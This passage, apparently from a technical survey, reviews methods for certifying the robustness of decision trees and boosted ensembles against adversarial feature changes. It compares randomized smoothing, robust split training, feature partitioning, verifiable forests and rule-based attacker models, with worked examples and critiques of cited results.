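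Certified accuracy is a better guide, although it can mislead at large radii. On the breast-cancer data, the collapsed ensemble had a certified accuracy of 25.5% at an l2 radius of 0.75, compared with 8.8% for the ensemble trained on perturbed records, even though the latter was right 99.3% of the time with no attack.

Noise-aware training doesn't always prevent a collapse. On the shoe images, the noise-aware ensemble had an accuracy of 86.5% and an average radius of 1.72 at a Gaussian standard deviation of 0.5. At a standard deviation of 4, its accuracy was only 57.1%, although its average radius of 2.14 was the highest of the six noise levels.

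*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that researchers should stop using the average certified radius. Anyone who does report it should at least also report accuracy, and compare both values with those of a model that always gives the same answer.

### Deeper trees

The same calculation works for a single tree of any depth, using the tree's leaf boxes instead of the steps of a meta-stump. The noise is independent across features, so the probability that a noisy input lands in a box is the product of the probabilities that each feature lands in its interval.

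Suppose a leaf requires an income above 30 and at most 50, and the applicant's income is 40. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10, the noisy income falls in that interval with probability Φ(1) − Φ(−1) = 0.683, where Φ is the normal CDF. If the leaf also requires at most two missed payments, and a noisy copy of the applicant meets that condition with probability 0.9, it reaches the leaf with probability 0.683 × 0.9 = 0.615.

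Equation 15 in the paper misprints this formula, with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal CDF, in place of Φ. The income interval would then require Φ⁻¹(−1), which does not exist because Φ⁻¹ is defined only for probabilities.

Several trees can form an ensemble if no two test the same feature, since their outputs are then independent. If trees share features, the method gives wrong probabilities. Suppose two trees each output 1 only if income is above 30, and the applicant's income is exactly 30. Each tree outputs 1 on half of the noisy copies. They always agree, so both output 1 on 50% of the copies, but multiplying their probabilities gives 25%.

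Merging solves this problem for stumps with little computation, because a meta-stump has only one more step than the number of stumps merged into it. Merging deeper trees takes much more computation, because two trees with eight leaves each can produce up to 64 boxes, and each further tree of that size can multiply the number by eight.

Horváth and colleagues think this limit matters little in practice, because Wang and colleagues obtained much worse robustness results for tree ensembles than for stump ensembles. That argument is weak because Wang and colleagues used an incomplete verifier for the trees, which may have understated the trees' robustness. An organisation that already runs a boosted forest may also be unwilling to replace it with stumps, which can't represent how two features interact within one path.

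### Boosted forests need sampling

A boosted model usually has many trees that repeatedly split on the same informative features. One can smooth such a model by estimating p through sampling, as for a neural network.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* applies randomized smoothing to XGBoost and LightGBM on three network traffic datasets, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and 200 noisy copies per record. One version adds noise only to the features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes and port numbers, and its certificate covers changes to those features alone. The other adds noise to every feature. Neither model was trained with noise. The table shows certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.05.

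| Data | XGBoost, noise on attacker's features | XGBoost, noise on all features | LightGBM, noise on attacker's features | LightGBM, noise on all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 53% | 73% | 37% | 17% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 67% | 73% | 80% | 87% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 74% | 3% | 67% | 18% |

The results range from 3% to 87%, and the paper gives two contradictory explanations for them. It first attributes the inconsistency to tree ensembles being unstable under any input noise unless they are trained with it. It then attributes the higher results to trees tolerating continuous noise well, and concludes that only language models need noise in training.

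Neither instability under any noise nor a general tolerance of noise explains the whole table, which includes scores of 80% and 87% as well as 3%. On RT-IoT2022, the same XGBoost model scores 74% when the noise affects 27 features and 3% when it affects all 83, so its stability evidently depends on which features the noise reaches. On CIC-IDS-2018, XGBoost does better when the noise affects more features, which neither explanation accounts for. The test sets contain only 120 to 168 records, but most of these gaps are too wide to be due to chance.

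Some evidence suggests that trees cope better with noise than language models do. Without noise in training, the study's two language models had certified accuracies of 14% to 57% on the first two datasets when the noise was limited to the attacker's features, compared with 37% to 80% for the trees. Training with noise raised the language models' accuracies to between 68% and 100%. The study did not train the trees with noise, so it does not show how much they would gain, although the stump results suggest that the gain could be large.

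Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, train a boosted forest with noise. Their LightGBM model has 100 trees and classifies Windows programs from 2,381 features. To make a noisy copy of a program's features, they divide the features into groups of about 50 and set a random 20% of the groups to zero. They then add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to a random 10% of the features in the other groups. The smoothed model takes a vote over 50 noisy copies.

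The smoothed model withstands random corruption well. With 40% of the feature groups corrupted, its accuracy fell only from 99.81% to 99.32%, while the ordinary model's fell from 99.75% to 90.28%. But random corruption is much easier to withstand than a deliberate attack, and the main results don't include certified accuracy.

Giri and colleagues' certificate is not valid because it uses the Gaussian radius formula, which requires Gaussian noise on every feature that the attacker may change. Their scheme adds Gaussian noise to a given feature in only 8% of the copies. It sets the feature to zero in 20% of them and leaves it unchanged in the other 72%.

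The guarantee can fail for a simple tree. Suppose the tree answers "malicious" if one feature is at most 5, and the input's value is just below 5. The tree gives that answer on the 72% of copies that keep the exact value, the 20% where it is zero, and about half of the remaining 8%, so p is 0.96. Even with an allowance for using only 50 copies, the formula gives a certified radius of about 0.2. But an attacker can raise the feature to just above 5, a change far smaller than that radius, which changes the answer on 72% of the copies and reverses the vote.

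A valid certificate has to be derived from the noise that the classifier receives. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach for network traffic, where an attacker can pad packets, delay them or insert dummy ones. It uses noise designed to imitate these changes and derives the safe region from that noise. The method works with any type of model, so it could also be applied to a boosted forest, though the forest would have to run on many noisy copies of each input, as is usual with smoothing.

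## What guarantees can trees have without smoothing?

A direct guarantee covers the unsmoothed model. Exact verifiers can provide one, but after standard training, often few inputs can be certified. Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted trees in the standard way to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. The trees classified 99.6% of the test images correctly, but only 10.4% were guaranteed to stay correctly classified when every pixel could change by up to 0.3. Direct methods therefore change the training, either to make more inputs robust or to make robustness easier to check.

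### Splits that allow for an attack

Standard training ignores how far each record lies from a split's threshold. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) account for this distance in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. For each possible split, they find the records that an attacker could move across the threshold and score the split as if each of these records were on whichever side makes the score worst.

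In the earlier example of ten borrowers, feature A separated the classes perfectly at 0.5, while feature B misplaced one defaulter. If an attacker can move each value by 0.03, two defaulters and two good payers can cross the threshold on feature A. In the worst case all four cross, leaving each group with three records of one class and two of the other, and the impurity rises from 0 to 0.48. Other thresholds on feature A have a worst-case impurity of at least 0.375. No record can cross the threshold on feature B, so its impurity stays at 0.17 and training now picks feature B.

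If 30 records are within reach of a threshold, there are 2^30 ways to split them between its two sides, too many to try during training. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues try only four arrangements: no record moves, every record in reach goes left, every one goes right, or every one changes sides. This can miss the worst case. Suppose one defaulter is far below a threshold, another is far above it, and four good payers are just above it. Moving two of the good payers below the threshold gives both sides the same mix and an impurity of 0.44, but none of the four arrangements gives more than 0.27.

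Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, avoid the problem for Gini impurity, which is highest when both sides have the same mix of classes. A short formula gives the number of records to move, and computing it takes the same time however many are in reach. Their program, GROOT, also tests thresholds at which a record just comes into reach. Its training time grows with the number of records at the same rate as an ordinary tree's, and it was about 100 times faster than Treant, a more exhaustive method.

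They compared single trees with at most four tests per path on 14 datasets, with an l-infinity radius of 0.1. Averaged over the datasets, ordinary trees were both correct and robust on 56% of test records, compared with 75% for trees trained with the four-arrangement shortcut and 77% for GROOT trees. These figures are exact because each model is a single tree. The gains varied widely between datasets. On a spam dataset the share rose from 34% to 87%, while on two others the ordinary tree was already as robust as the other trees.

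Robust splits also help ensembles. For 1,000 boosted trees that distinguish 2s from 6s, Chen and colleagues raised the average smallest attack from 0.064 to 0.315 under l-infinity, while accuracy fell from 99.8% to 99.7%. On RNA data, the same change in training raised the smallest attack from 0.034 to 0.054 but lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Robust splits don't certify anything without a verifier run on the finished ensemble, and the exact solver ran out of time on two of the larger models.

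### Training on the worst-case loss

For ensembles of stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein compute the worst case exactly during training. They use the fact that an l-infinity attacker has a separate limit for every feature. If F_k is the sum of all stumps that test feature k, and δ_k is the change to that feature, then

min over all |δ_k| ≤ r of Σ F_k(x_k + δ_k) = Σ min over |δ_k| ≤ r of F_k(x_k + δ_k).

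For T stumps, computing the right-hand side takes about T · log T steps, mostly to sort the thresholds.

The earlier example of three stumps shows why the rule is specific to l-infinity. Two stumps tested u and one tested v, the input was u = 5, v = 5, and the attacker needed a positive total. The stumps for u contribute −4, or 1 if u moves by 1. The stump for v contributes −2, or 3 if v moves by 3. With an l-infinity radius of 3.5, the attacker can make both changes and reach 4. With an l1 radius of 3.5, adding the best result for each feature still gives 4, but the attacker can make only one of the changes because both together need a distance of 4. The highest possible total is therefore −1. Wang and colleagues note that under l2, too, how far one feature can move depends on how far the others move.

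Training computes the boosting loss from the exact worst-case output instead of the ordinary output. Suppose an ensemble favours the correct class by 0.8 on some record, but an attacker could lower this margin to −0.4. Ordinary boosting would give the record a weight of exp(−0.8) ≈ 0.45 when fitting the next tree. Using the worst-case output raises the weight to exp(0.4) ≈ 1.49, so records that an attacker could flip have more influence on the next tree.

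For deeper trees, the exact worst case is too slow to compute, so Andriushchenko and Hein add up each tree's worst output instead. This bound is loose when two trees would need incompatible changes to the input to reach their worst outputs. After standard training, it certified none of the images of 2s and 6s at radius 0.3, though the true share was 10.4%. After training to minimize a loss based on this bound, it certified 95.9%, and the true share was 96.2%. The bound probably becomes tight because this training penalizes the cases where it is loose.

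The table shows exact results for boosted trees with up to four tests per path. "Robust" is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every attack within the radius.

| Data | l-infinity radius | Standard: accuracy / robust | Robust splits: accuracy / robust | Worst-case loss: accuracy / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 99.6% / 10.4% | 99.5% / 93.1% | 99.3% / 96.2% |
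| Fashion-MNIST, shoes | 0.1 | 98.3% / 0.2% | 96.9% / 86.8% | 96.4% / 92.0% |
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 99.3% / 19.0% | 99.3% / 86.9% | 99.3% / 93.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 77.3% / 44.8% | 77.9% / 59.7% | 72.7% / 64.3% |
| RNA | 0.025 | 96.6% / 62.4% | 89.8% / 75.8% | 93.1% / 78.7% |
| Speed-limit signs, 30 or 70 | 0.031 | 85.8% / 68.6% | 88.5% / 71.2% | 86.2% / 79.1% |

The placement of thresholds explains much of the gain on handwritten digits. More than 80% of the pixels are either 0 or 1. Standard training often puts thresholds close to those values, so a tiny change to a pixel can cross them. The robust model almost always puts its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, so a pixel of 0 or 1 has to change by at least 0.3 to cross one of these.

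The method also did well against neural networks with certificates. On all ten digits, the trees had an accuracy of 97.3% and a certified accuracy of 87.5% at radius 0.3. Their certified accuracy was higher than that of two of the three convolutional networks in the comparison, but the best network reached 92.0%. Training the trees is slower, since the time grows with the square of the number of records.

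### Trees that share no features

Under l0 an attacker can set a feature to any value, so moving thresholds away from the data doesn't help. In *Feature partitioning for robust tree ensembles and their certification in adversarial scenarios*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2021) instead limit how many trees any one feature can influence. To protect against b changed features, they randomly divide the features into 2b + 1 groups and train one tree on each.

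Each feature is used by only one tree, so changing b features can corrupt at most b votes. If all 2b + 1 trees are right before the attack, at least b + 1 stay right, and so does the majority vote. For b = 2, the guarantee requires all five trees to be right, because if one is already wrong, the attacker only has to corrupt two more to make the majority wrong.

Trees trained on small groups of features are weak, so Calzavara and colleagues repeat the division many times and pool the trees. Sixty divisions into five groups give 300 trees, and changing two features can affect at most 120 of them. The vote is provably safe if no more than 29 trees are wrong before the change.

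Checking the paths that each input takes through the trees can certify more inputs. For each feature, the program counts the correct trees that test it on the input's path, then adds up the b largest counts, where b is the number of features the attacker can change. If the sum is too small to reverse the vote, no attack exists. Suppose an attacker can change two features and must corrupt five trees. One feature appears on the paths of trees 1, 2 and 3, and the other on those of trees 2, 3 and 4. The counts add up to 6, so this quick test fails. A slower test counts each tree only once, which gives four, and certifies the input if no other pair of features reaches five. Only inputs that fail both tests need an exhaustive search.

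On breast-cancer data with 30 features, the method was clearly better than a random forest only against the strongest attacker.

| Features the attacker may change | Random forest | Feature partitioning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.7% | 91.2% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 85.1% |
| 3 | 61.4% | 81.6% |

On the Wine dataset, with three changed features, the random forest got every test record wrong and the partitioned forest got 61.1% right. This difference is less impressive than it looks, because 73.0% of the records belong to one class, so always predicting that class would have done better than either forest. The partitioned forest divided the dataset's 13 features into 11 groups, which left most trees with a single feature. The method needs many features that are each informative, and tables with a dozen columns may not have enough.

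### Ensembles that are easy to check

Robustness is hard to verify in ordinary ensembles because trees interact. Suppose three trees test the same feature at thresholds of 10, 12 and 17, and an attacker can move its value by up to 2. From 11, the attacker can change the first tree's output by lowering the value to 10, or the second's by raising it above 12, but not both. Thresholds at 12 and 17 never cause this conflict, since no value is within 2 of both.

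*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) trains forests in which such conflicts can't occur. Any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees must be more than twice the attacker's radius apart, so the attacker can't push a feature across thresholds in two trees. Attacks on different trees therefore change different features, and the attacker can combine them.

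This makes the exact check easy for a majority vote. The program finds the smallest attack on each tree, sorts these attacks by distance, and combines them in that order until a majority of the trees vote wrongly. Suppose an attacker can corrupt four of five trees by moving one feature each, at distances of 0.3, 0.4, 1.2 and 1.5, and the thresholds are far enough apart for a radius of 2. Three wrong votes are enough, so the smallest attack has an l1 distance of 0.3 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.9, an l2 distance of √(0.09 + 0.16 + 1.44) = 1.3 and an l-infinity distance of 1.2. Under l0, a feature can move to any value, so the trees can't share features at all, which is feature partitioning again.

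Ordinary forests don't meet the condition. In the datasets Calzavara and colleagues tried, any two trees of a forest broke it because the trees reuse the same important features at the same thresholds. Their program trains more trees than it needs, picks those with the fewest conflicts, and pushes the remaining close thresholds apart by random amounts. This process can fail or damage the trees.

The program checked a new forest of 101 trees, trained to tell 2s from 6s, on the whole test set in 129 seconds. A leading verifier for ordinary forests took 22,220 seconds on a conventional forest of the same size and left 168 images undecided. Both forests had an accuracy of 99%. At an l-infinity radius of 0.015, the new forest was robust on 94% of the images and the conventional one on 62% to 72%. On malware data, accuracy fell from 98% to 88%, while robustness rose from 78% to 88%. On web spam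 at the largest radius, the new forest lost nine points of accuracy and gained only one point of robustness.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to boosting, where trees output numbers instead of votes. Under l-infinity, the attacker picks the most damaging reachable leaf in every tree, and the values of these leaves are summed. Andriushchenko and Hein use the same sum as a bound, but here it is exact because the trees can't conflict. The check takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

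Under l0, l1 and l2, the attacker must split one budget among the trees, and the problem remains NP-hard. Suppose one tree's output can rise by 0.1 at a distance of 1 or by 0.6 at a distance of 5, and another's can rise by 0.6 at a distance of 4. With an l1 budget of 5, the best attack raises the first tree's output by 0.1 and the second's by 0.6, for a total of 0.7. Dynamic programming, as used for the knapsack problem, finds the best combination, and it is fast when the budget is a small whole number, as it usually is under l0.

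Boosting seems to tolerate the restriction better than voting, perhaps because each tree can make up for the weaknesses of earlier ones. On three datasets, accuracy was unchanged to the nearest percentage point under l-infinity and fell by at most three points under l0 and l1. Checking 500 images of clothing at the largest l-infinity radius took 4 seconds, compared with 3,448 seconds for a conventional model of the same size. On images of 2s and 6s, however, checking the conventional model took the same time or less.

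Robustness did not always improve. The restricted model was robust on 66% of the clothing images at an l1 radius of 0.15, compared with 72% for the conventional model. Calzavara and colleagues attribute cases like this to the restricted models being smaller, and suggest choosing models by their robustness, which fast checks make practical.

### What robust training costs

The most recent broad comparison, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), trained eight kinds of tree ensemble on six datasets and used an exact solver to measure their robustness to l-infinity perturbations.

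| Model | Card fraud: accuracy / robust | Training time | Ionosphere: accuracy / robust | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 77% / 10% | 0.3 s | 92% / 83% | 0.2 s |
| Forest with Chen and colleagues' splits | 76% / 73% | 2.2 s | 94% / 88% | 0.3 s |
| GROOT forest | 77% / 76% | 2.5 s | 94% / 92% | 0.5 s |
| Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted stumps | 78% / 78% | 2,823 s | 92% / 90% | 36 s |

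Training forests for robustness reduces accuracy only slightly here and takes seconds. The fraud result may exaggerate the benefit and depend heavily on tuning, because the study chose each radius so that an ordinary forest would lose about a tenth of its correct answers, but the forest in the table lost 87% of them. On census and German credit data, the ordinary forest lost only one and three points to the attacker, so there was little robustness to gain.

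Equal figures for accuracy and robustness can also be misleading, because a model that always predicts the same class would have them too. According to the study, some of its ordinary boosted models may have gained robustness on the fraud data by mostly predicting the larger class.

Verification often takes longer than training. Forests trained with GROOT or with Chen and colleagues' splits took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, and verification time grew roughly exponentially with the depth and number of trees. Boosted models were generally quicker to verify. The study's times for robust stumps are higher than necessary because it used the general solver instead of the much faster exact check for stumps. The study also states that nobody has designed a training method for fast verification, which overlooks the work of Calzavara and colleagues.

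None of the eight models was smoothed, though one was a forest trained on noisy records and run without noise. On the credit data it had the highest accuracy, 78%, but was robust on only 50% of the records, compared with 70% for the ordinary forest. Training a forest with noise but running it without noise can evidently make it less robust.

### Direct guarantees compared with smoothing

The choice between smoothing and direct methods depends first on the distance. Smoothing has the clearest advantage under l1 and l2, where even ordinary stump ensembles are hard to check exactly. Direct methods have the advantage under l-infinity, because certificates based only on smoothed probabilities shrink as features are added.

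| Guarantee | Distance | Limit on the model | Work per prediction | Work per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree with robust splits | any, though training targets l-infinity | one tree | one path | one visit to each node |
| Boosted stumps, worst-case loss | l-infinity | one split per tree | one test per stump | sorting the thresholds |
| Feature partitioning | l0 | needs many informative features | one path per tree | counting votes, sometimes a search |
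| Forest with separated thresholds | any, up to the radius used in training | thresholds must stay apart | one path per tree | one visit to each node and a sort |
| Smoothed restricted tree | l0, binary features | each feature tested once | every node | nodes × squared radius |
| Smoothed stumps | l1 or l2, plus changed categories | one split per tree | one pass over all possible totals | the same pass and a formula |
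| Smoothed boosted forest | depends on the noise | none | many noisy copies | usually thousands of noisy copies |

The extra work per prediction is small for a single smoothed tree but can be considerable for a large boosted forest.

A single tree with robust splits also keeps one readable path for each prediction, which a smoothed tree loses. Ensembles are hard to read with or without smoothing, although one can still inspect their thresholds, as Andriushchenko and Hein did.

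Nobody seems to have directly tested how much accuracy each approach loses. The studies of robust splits, worst-case loss, feature partitioning and separated thresholds don't include a smoothed tree, and neither does the 2025 comparison. Andriushchenko and Hein left smoothing out of their comparison with neural networks on the grounds that it was competitive only for small l-infinity radii. Horváth and colleagues' comparison with ordinary stumps doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing, because the training also differed.

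Results from separate studies rarely show whether smoothed or unsmoothed trees have stronger guarantees. On images of 2s and 6s, smoothed stumps reached a certified accuracy of 89.6% at an l2 radius of 0.8, and Andriushchenko and Hein's trees were robust on 96.2% of images at an l-infinity radius of 0.3. Neither result implies the other, because the norms differ. An l2 radius of 0.8 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.8/√784 ≈ 0.029, since an attacker could change every pixel. An l-infinity radius of 0.3 guarantees an l2 radius of only 0.3, since an attacker could put the whole change into one pixel.

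The l1 figures are more comparable, if both studies scaled pixels from 0 to 1. Smoothed stumps certified 94% of these digits at a radius of 1, while the boosted trees with separated thresholds were robust on 84% at a radius of 0.15. Smoothing did much better, but Calzavara and colleagues trained their trees to be easy to verify, not to resist attacks.

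## Do these certificates cover what real attackers do?

Most of the certificates so far assume that an attacker can make any change within a given radius of the input and none beyond it. Real attackers rarely work like this. A loan applicant can easily leave a debt off a form, has to work harder to show a higher income, and can't change their date of birth. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends this kind of certificate but acknowledges the mismatch. The assumed attacker is too weak, because real attackers can go beyond the radius, and also too strong, because real attackers can't adjust every feature at will.

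### What a radius allows for each feature

If an attacker changes each of d features by t, the l2 distance is √(d·t²) = t√d. An l2 certificate of radius R therefore covers a change to every feature only if each change is at most R/√d. Cullen and colleagues give the general rule. A certificate of radius R under lp guarantees a radius of R · d^(1/q − 1/p) under lq if q is larger than p, and a radius of R if q is smaller. For 100 features and a certified radius of 1, this gives:

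| Certificate | Guaranteed l1 radius | Guaranteed l2 radius | Guaranteed l-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1, radius 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| l2, radius 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| l-infinity, radius 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the features that the attacker can change count towards d. If the attacker controls four of the 100 features, an l2 radius of 1 covers a change of 0.5 to each of those four.

There is no such conversion to l0 in general, because an l0 attacker can change a feature by any amount. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, changing k features gives an l2 distance of at most √k, so an l2 radius of 1 covers any change to one feature. Many of the l2 radii in earlier sections are below 1, and a radius of 0.8, for example, doesn't cover changing a single pixel from black to white.

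### Features that move together

A distance treats features as if an attacker could change each one separately, but one real action often changes several. The fingerprints in the Bace experiment are an example. A Morgan fingerprint records which small neighbourhoods of atoms occur in a molecule, often up to two bonds from a central atom. An atom in the middle of a long chain belongs to nine such neighbourhoods: the atom alone, three that extend one bond from their centre, and five that extend two. Replacing that atom can remove all nine and create nine new ones, so one chemical edit can flip up to 18 features. The number is lower if some neighbourhoods also occur elsewhere in the molecule or share a feature.

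An l0 radius of 1 therefore doesn't mean that the prediction survives one attacker action. With α = 0.75, the smoothed five-feature tree is safe at (1,1,1,1,1) from any single flip, but one action that flips both x4 and x5 changes its prediction.

The radius also includes changes that nobody can make. Any molecule that contains a large group of atoms also contains the smaller groups inside it, but flipping a single bit can produce a fingerprint that records the large group without one of the smaller ones. Impossible inputs like this can't make a certificate false, but they can prevent the verifier from issuing one.

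When the possible edits are few enough to list, one can check them directly. For a smoothed tree with 1,023 tests, computing the exact scores of 10,000 edited molecules takes only about ten million steps. The result covers only the listed edits, but each is a real chemical change.

### Features with different costs

Some features can be harder or more expensive for an attacker to change than others, and a single feature can be easier to change in one direction than in the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, note that buying a new domain name costs a spammer less than renting a new server. Malware authors can easily remove a digital signature from a file, but adding one from Microsoft is much harder.

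An expert rates the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. Each rating limits how far the feature can change in that direction, so a feature with the value 0.5 could rise to 0.9 but fall only to 0.45. Training then scores each split by the worst outcome these limits allow, much like the robust splits for l-infinity.

On a dataset of links posted by Twitter spammers, the best of 19 models raised the cost of evasion by a factor of 10.6 compared with ordinary training. This cost comes from the same kind of expert judgement used in training, so the result depends on those judgements being right. Allowing the attacker wider ranges during training generally lowered accuracy and did not always make the model more robust.

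Giving each feature its own range still produces a box, so the exact methods for l-infinity, such as the clique search and the check for boosted stumps, can verify robustness within these limits with almost no modification.

The dynamic program for smoothed restricted trees can also handle costs if they are whole numbers. Each flip then subtracts the feature's cost from the budget instead of 1. Suppose that in the five-feature tree, flipping x1 or x4 costs 2 and flipping any other feature costs 1. With a budget of 2, the worst attack at (1,1,1,1,1) flips x4 and leaves a score of 0.621, so the prediction is safe. With a budget of 3, the attacker can flip x1 and x5, which lowers the score to 0.402.

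### Attackers described by rules

Ranges let the attacker push every feature to its limit at once, so they don't capture an attacker with limited resources. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) instead describes the attacker by a list of rewriting rules and a total budget. Each rule names a feature, the values at which the rule applies (its precondition), the amounts the attacker may add, and how much of the budget each use takes. The attacker can apply rules in any order and repeat them until the budget runs out.

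Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2020), in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, use a small tree with two features, u and v. If v is at most 10, the tree tests u, and outputs +1 if u is at most 5 and −1 otherwise. The attacker has a budget of 10 and two rules:

| Rule | Precondition | Change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u is between 0 and 10 | lower u by up to 1 | 5 |
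| 2 | v is between 5 and 10 | raise v by up to 1 | 4 |

Suppose v is 8. Raising it above 10 would take three uses of rule 2. These would use 12 units of budget, more than the attacker has, so the attacker can only affect the test of u.

| Value of u | Original answer | What the attacker can do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | no rule raises u | safe |
| 6 | −1 | use rule 1 once, so u = 5 | answer changes |
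| 7 | −1 | use rule 1 twice, so u = 5 | answer changes |
| 8 | −1 | use rule 1 twice, so u = 6 | safe |

Moving u by about 1 is enough to change the answer for both the input with u = 4 and the input with u = 6. A certificate based on distance would therefore be the same for both, although this attacker can change the answer for only one of them.

### Training against the rules

Treant, the training method in the 2019 paper, chooses splits and leaf values to minimize the worst error that an attacker following given rules can cause. The paper illustrates the method with seven records whose targets are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and measures error as the sum of squared differences between outputs and targets. The first split sends the first three records left and the other four right, but the attacker can push the record with target 0 to the right.

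| Tree | Left leaf | Right side | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary leaf values | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| Leaf values chosen for the attack | −1.5 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Right leaf split again | −1.5 | 1 and 2 | 3.75 |
| Right leaf split again, with a constraint | −1.5 | 1.5 and 2 | 3 |

The third row shows why it isn't enough to optimize one split at a time. The new split puts the third record in a leaf with the value 1, on the assumption that the attacker still pushes it to the right. But pushing it right would now cause an error of only 1, so the attacker does better by leaving it on the left, where the error is 2.25. The extra split therefore makes the worst case slightly worse. Treant avoids this by requiring that the attacker never gains by switching to a different attack as the tree grows. Here the constraint raises the new leaf's value to 1.5, so both choices cause an error of 2.25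 and the total error falls to 3.

To track attack costs correctly, Treant tests each attackable feature at most once on any path. This restriction is milder than the one in Lee and colleagues' smoothed trees, because different branches can still test the same feature.

Calzavara and colleagues tested forests of these trees on three datasets. In the census data, for example, claiming never to have married when divorced uses 1 unit of the attacker's budget, and increasing the reported working week by up to four hours uses 100. They found the worst attack on each test record by trying every relevant sequence of rules. The table shows each model's AUC under attack when trained and tested at the largest budget.

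| Data | Adversarial boosting | Robust splits, four-arrangement shortcut | Treant forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Wine quality | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Credit default | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The shortcut does little better than random guessing on the first two datasets. According to the paper, this is because the four arrangements miss some attacks and nothing protects against an attacker who switches attacks as the tree grows.

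### Turning the attacker into a program

Trying every sequence of rules becomes too slow as the budget grows. On census data, each increase roughly tripled the running time, and a budget of 100 took more than 12 hours. TreeCert, the tool in the 2020 paper, calculates an upper bound on the error instead.

TreeCert first translates the tree into a program made of if-statements. It models the attacker as a second program, which repeatedly picks a rule at random, checks the rule's precondition and the remaining budget, changes the feature and reduces the budget accordingly. The attacker program can stop at any point. TreeCert then analyses both programs by abstract interpretation, which tracks a set containing every value a variable could have, without running the program on each value separately.

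For the small tree above, let n₁ and n₂ be the number of times the attacker uses each rule. TreeCert derives these facts about the altered values u' and v':

- u' is between u − n₁ and u.
- v' is between v and v + n₂.
- n₁ and n₂ are not negative.
- 5n₁ + 4n₂ is at most 10.

TreeCert derives them once and reuses them for every test record. For u = 6 and v = 8, they limit v' to at most 10 but allow u' to be 5, so the leaf with the answer +1 is reachable and TreeCert reports a possible attack. If only leaves with the correct answer are reachable, TreeCert certifies the record.

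The method is sound but incomplete, partly because the facts above leave out the rules' preconditions. Suppose a tree has a threshold at 10.5 and a record has u = 11. Rule 1 doesn't apply to this record, but the facts still allow u' to be 10, so the analysis could raise a false alarm.

False alarms were rare in the experiments, which used single trees with up to 1,024 leaves. This table shows the share of wrong predictions at the largest budget for which Calzavara and colleagues report an exact result.

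| Data | No attack | Worst attack, exact | TreeCert's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| House prices | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Wine quality | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The bound was never more than 0.02 above the exact error, and the analysis always finished within an hour. The analysis is meant for larger budgets where exact search fails, so nobody can compare its bound with the exact error in those cases. On the wine data, the gap grew from 0.01 to 0.02 as the budget increased. The paper leaves ensembles to future work.

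TreeCert's guarantee also depends on the rules for what an attacker can change. Both studies chose their rules after examining the data, without evidence of how hard each change would be for a real applicant or fraudster. If the rules omit an easy change, an attacker can use it against a certified record.

### Noise on the features an attacker controls

Smoothing can account for what the attacker controls by adding noise to only some features. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* adds noise only to the features of a network connection that a remote attacker sets directly. The other features either depend partly on the attacker's behaviour, such as the average time between packets in both directions, or are outside the attacker's control, such as the size of the server's replies.

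If the features without noise stay fixed, the classifier's answer depends only on the noisy ones, so the usual radius formula holds. The earlier results for XGBoost and LightGBM used an l2 radius of 0.05. With 14 to 27 controllable features, that radius covers changing all of them at once by only about 0.01 each.

The study assumes an attacker who can change every controllable feature by 0.05, which requires a larger l2 radius. It reports certified accuracy at that radius for two language models, but not for the trees.

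| Data | Controllable features | l2 radius needed | LLaMA3-8B, radius 0.05 / needed radius | Qwen3-8B, radius 0.05 / needed radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 | 0.187 | 76% / 69% | 68% / 55% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 | 0.250 | 82% / 65% | 100% / 100% |
| RT-IoT2022, extra noise in training | 27 | 0.260 | 76% / 65% | 69% / 65% |

These certificates still hold only if the features an attacker partly controls stay fixed. But an attacker who delays outgoing packets also changes the average time between packets, so the certificate no longer applies if the classifier uses that average.

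The certificates also don't cover changes to binary flags in packet headers, which the attacker sets directly. Flipping a flag is a change of 1, but the largest radius the study can certify with 200 samples at this noise level is about 0.45. The study calls its certificate conservative for flags because an attacker limited to a radius of 0.15 can't flip one, but a real attacker isn't limited to that radius. Horváth and colleagues' joint certificates avoid this problem for stumps by handling categorical features separately from the noise.

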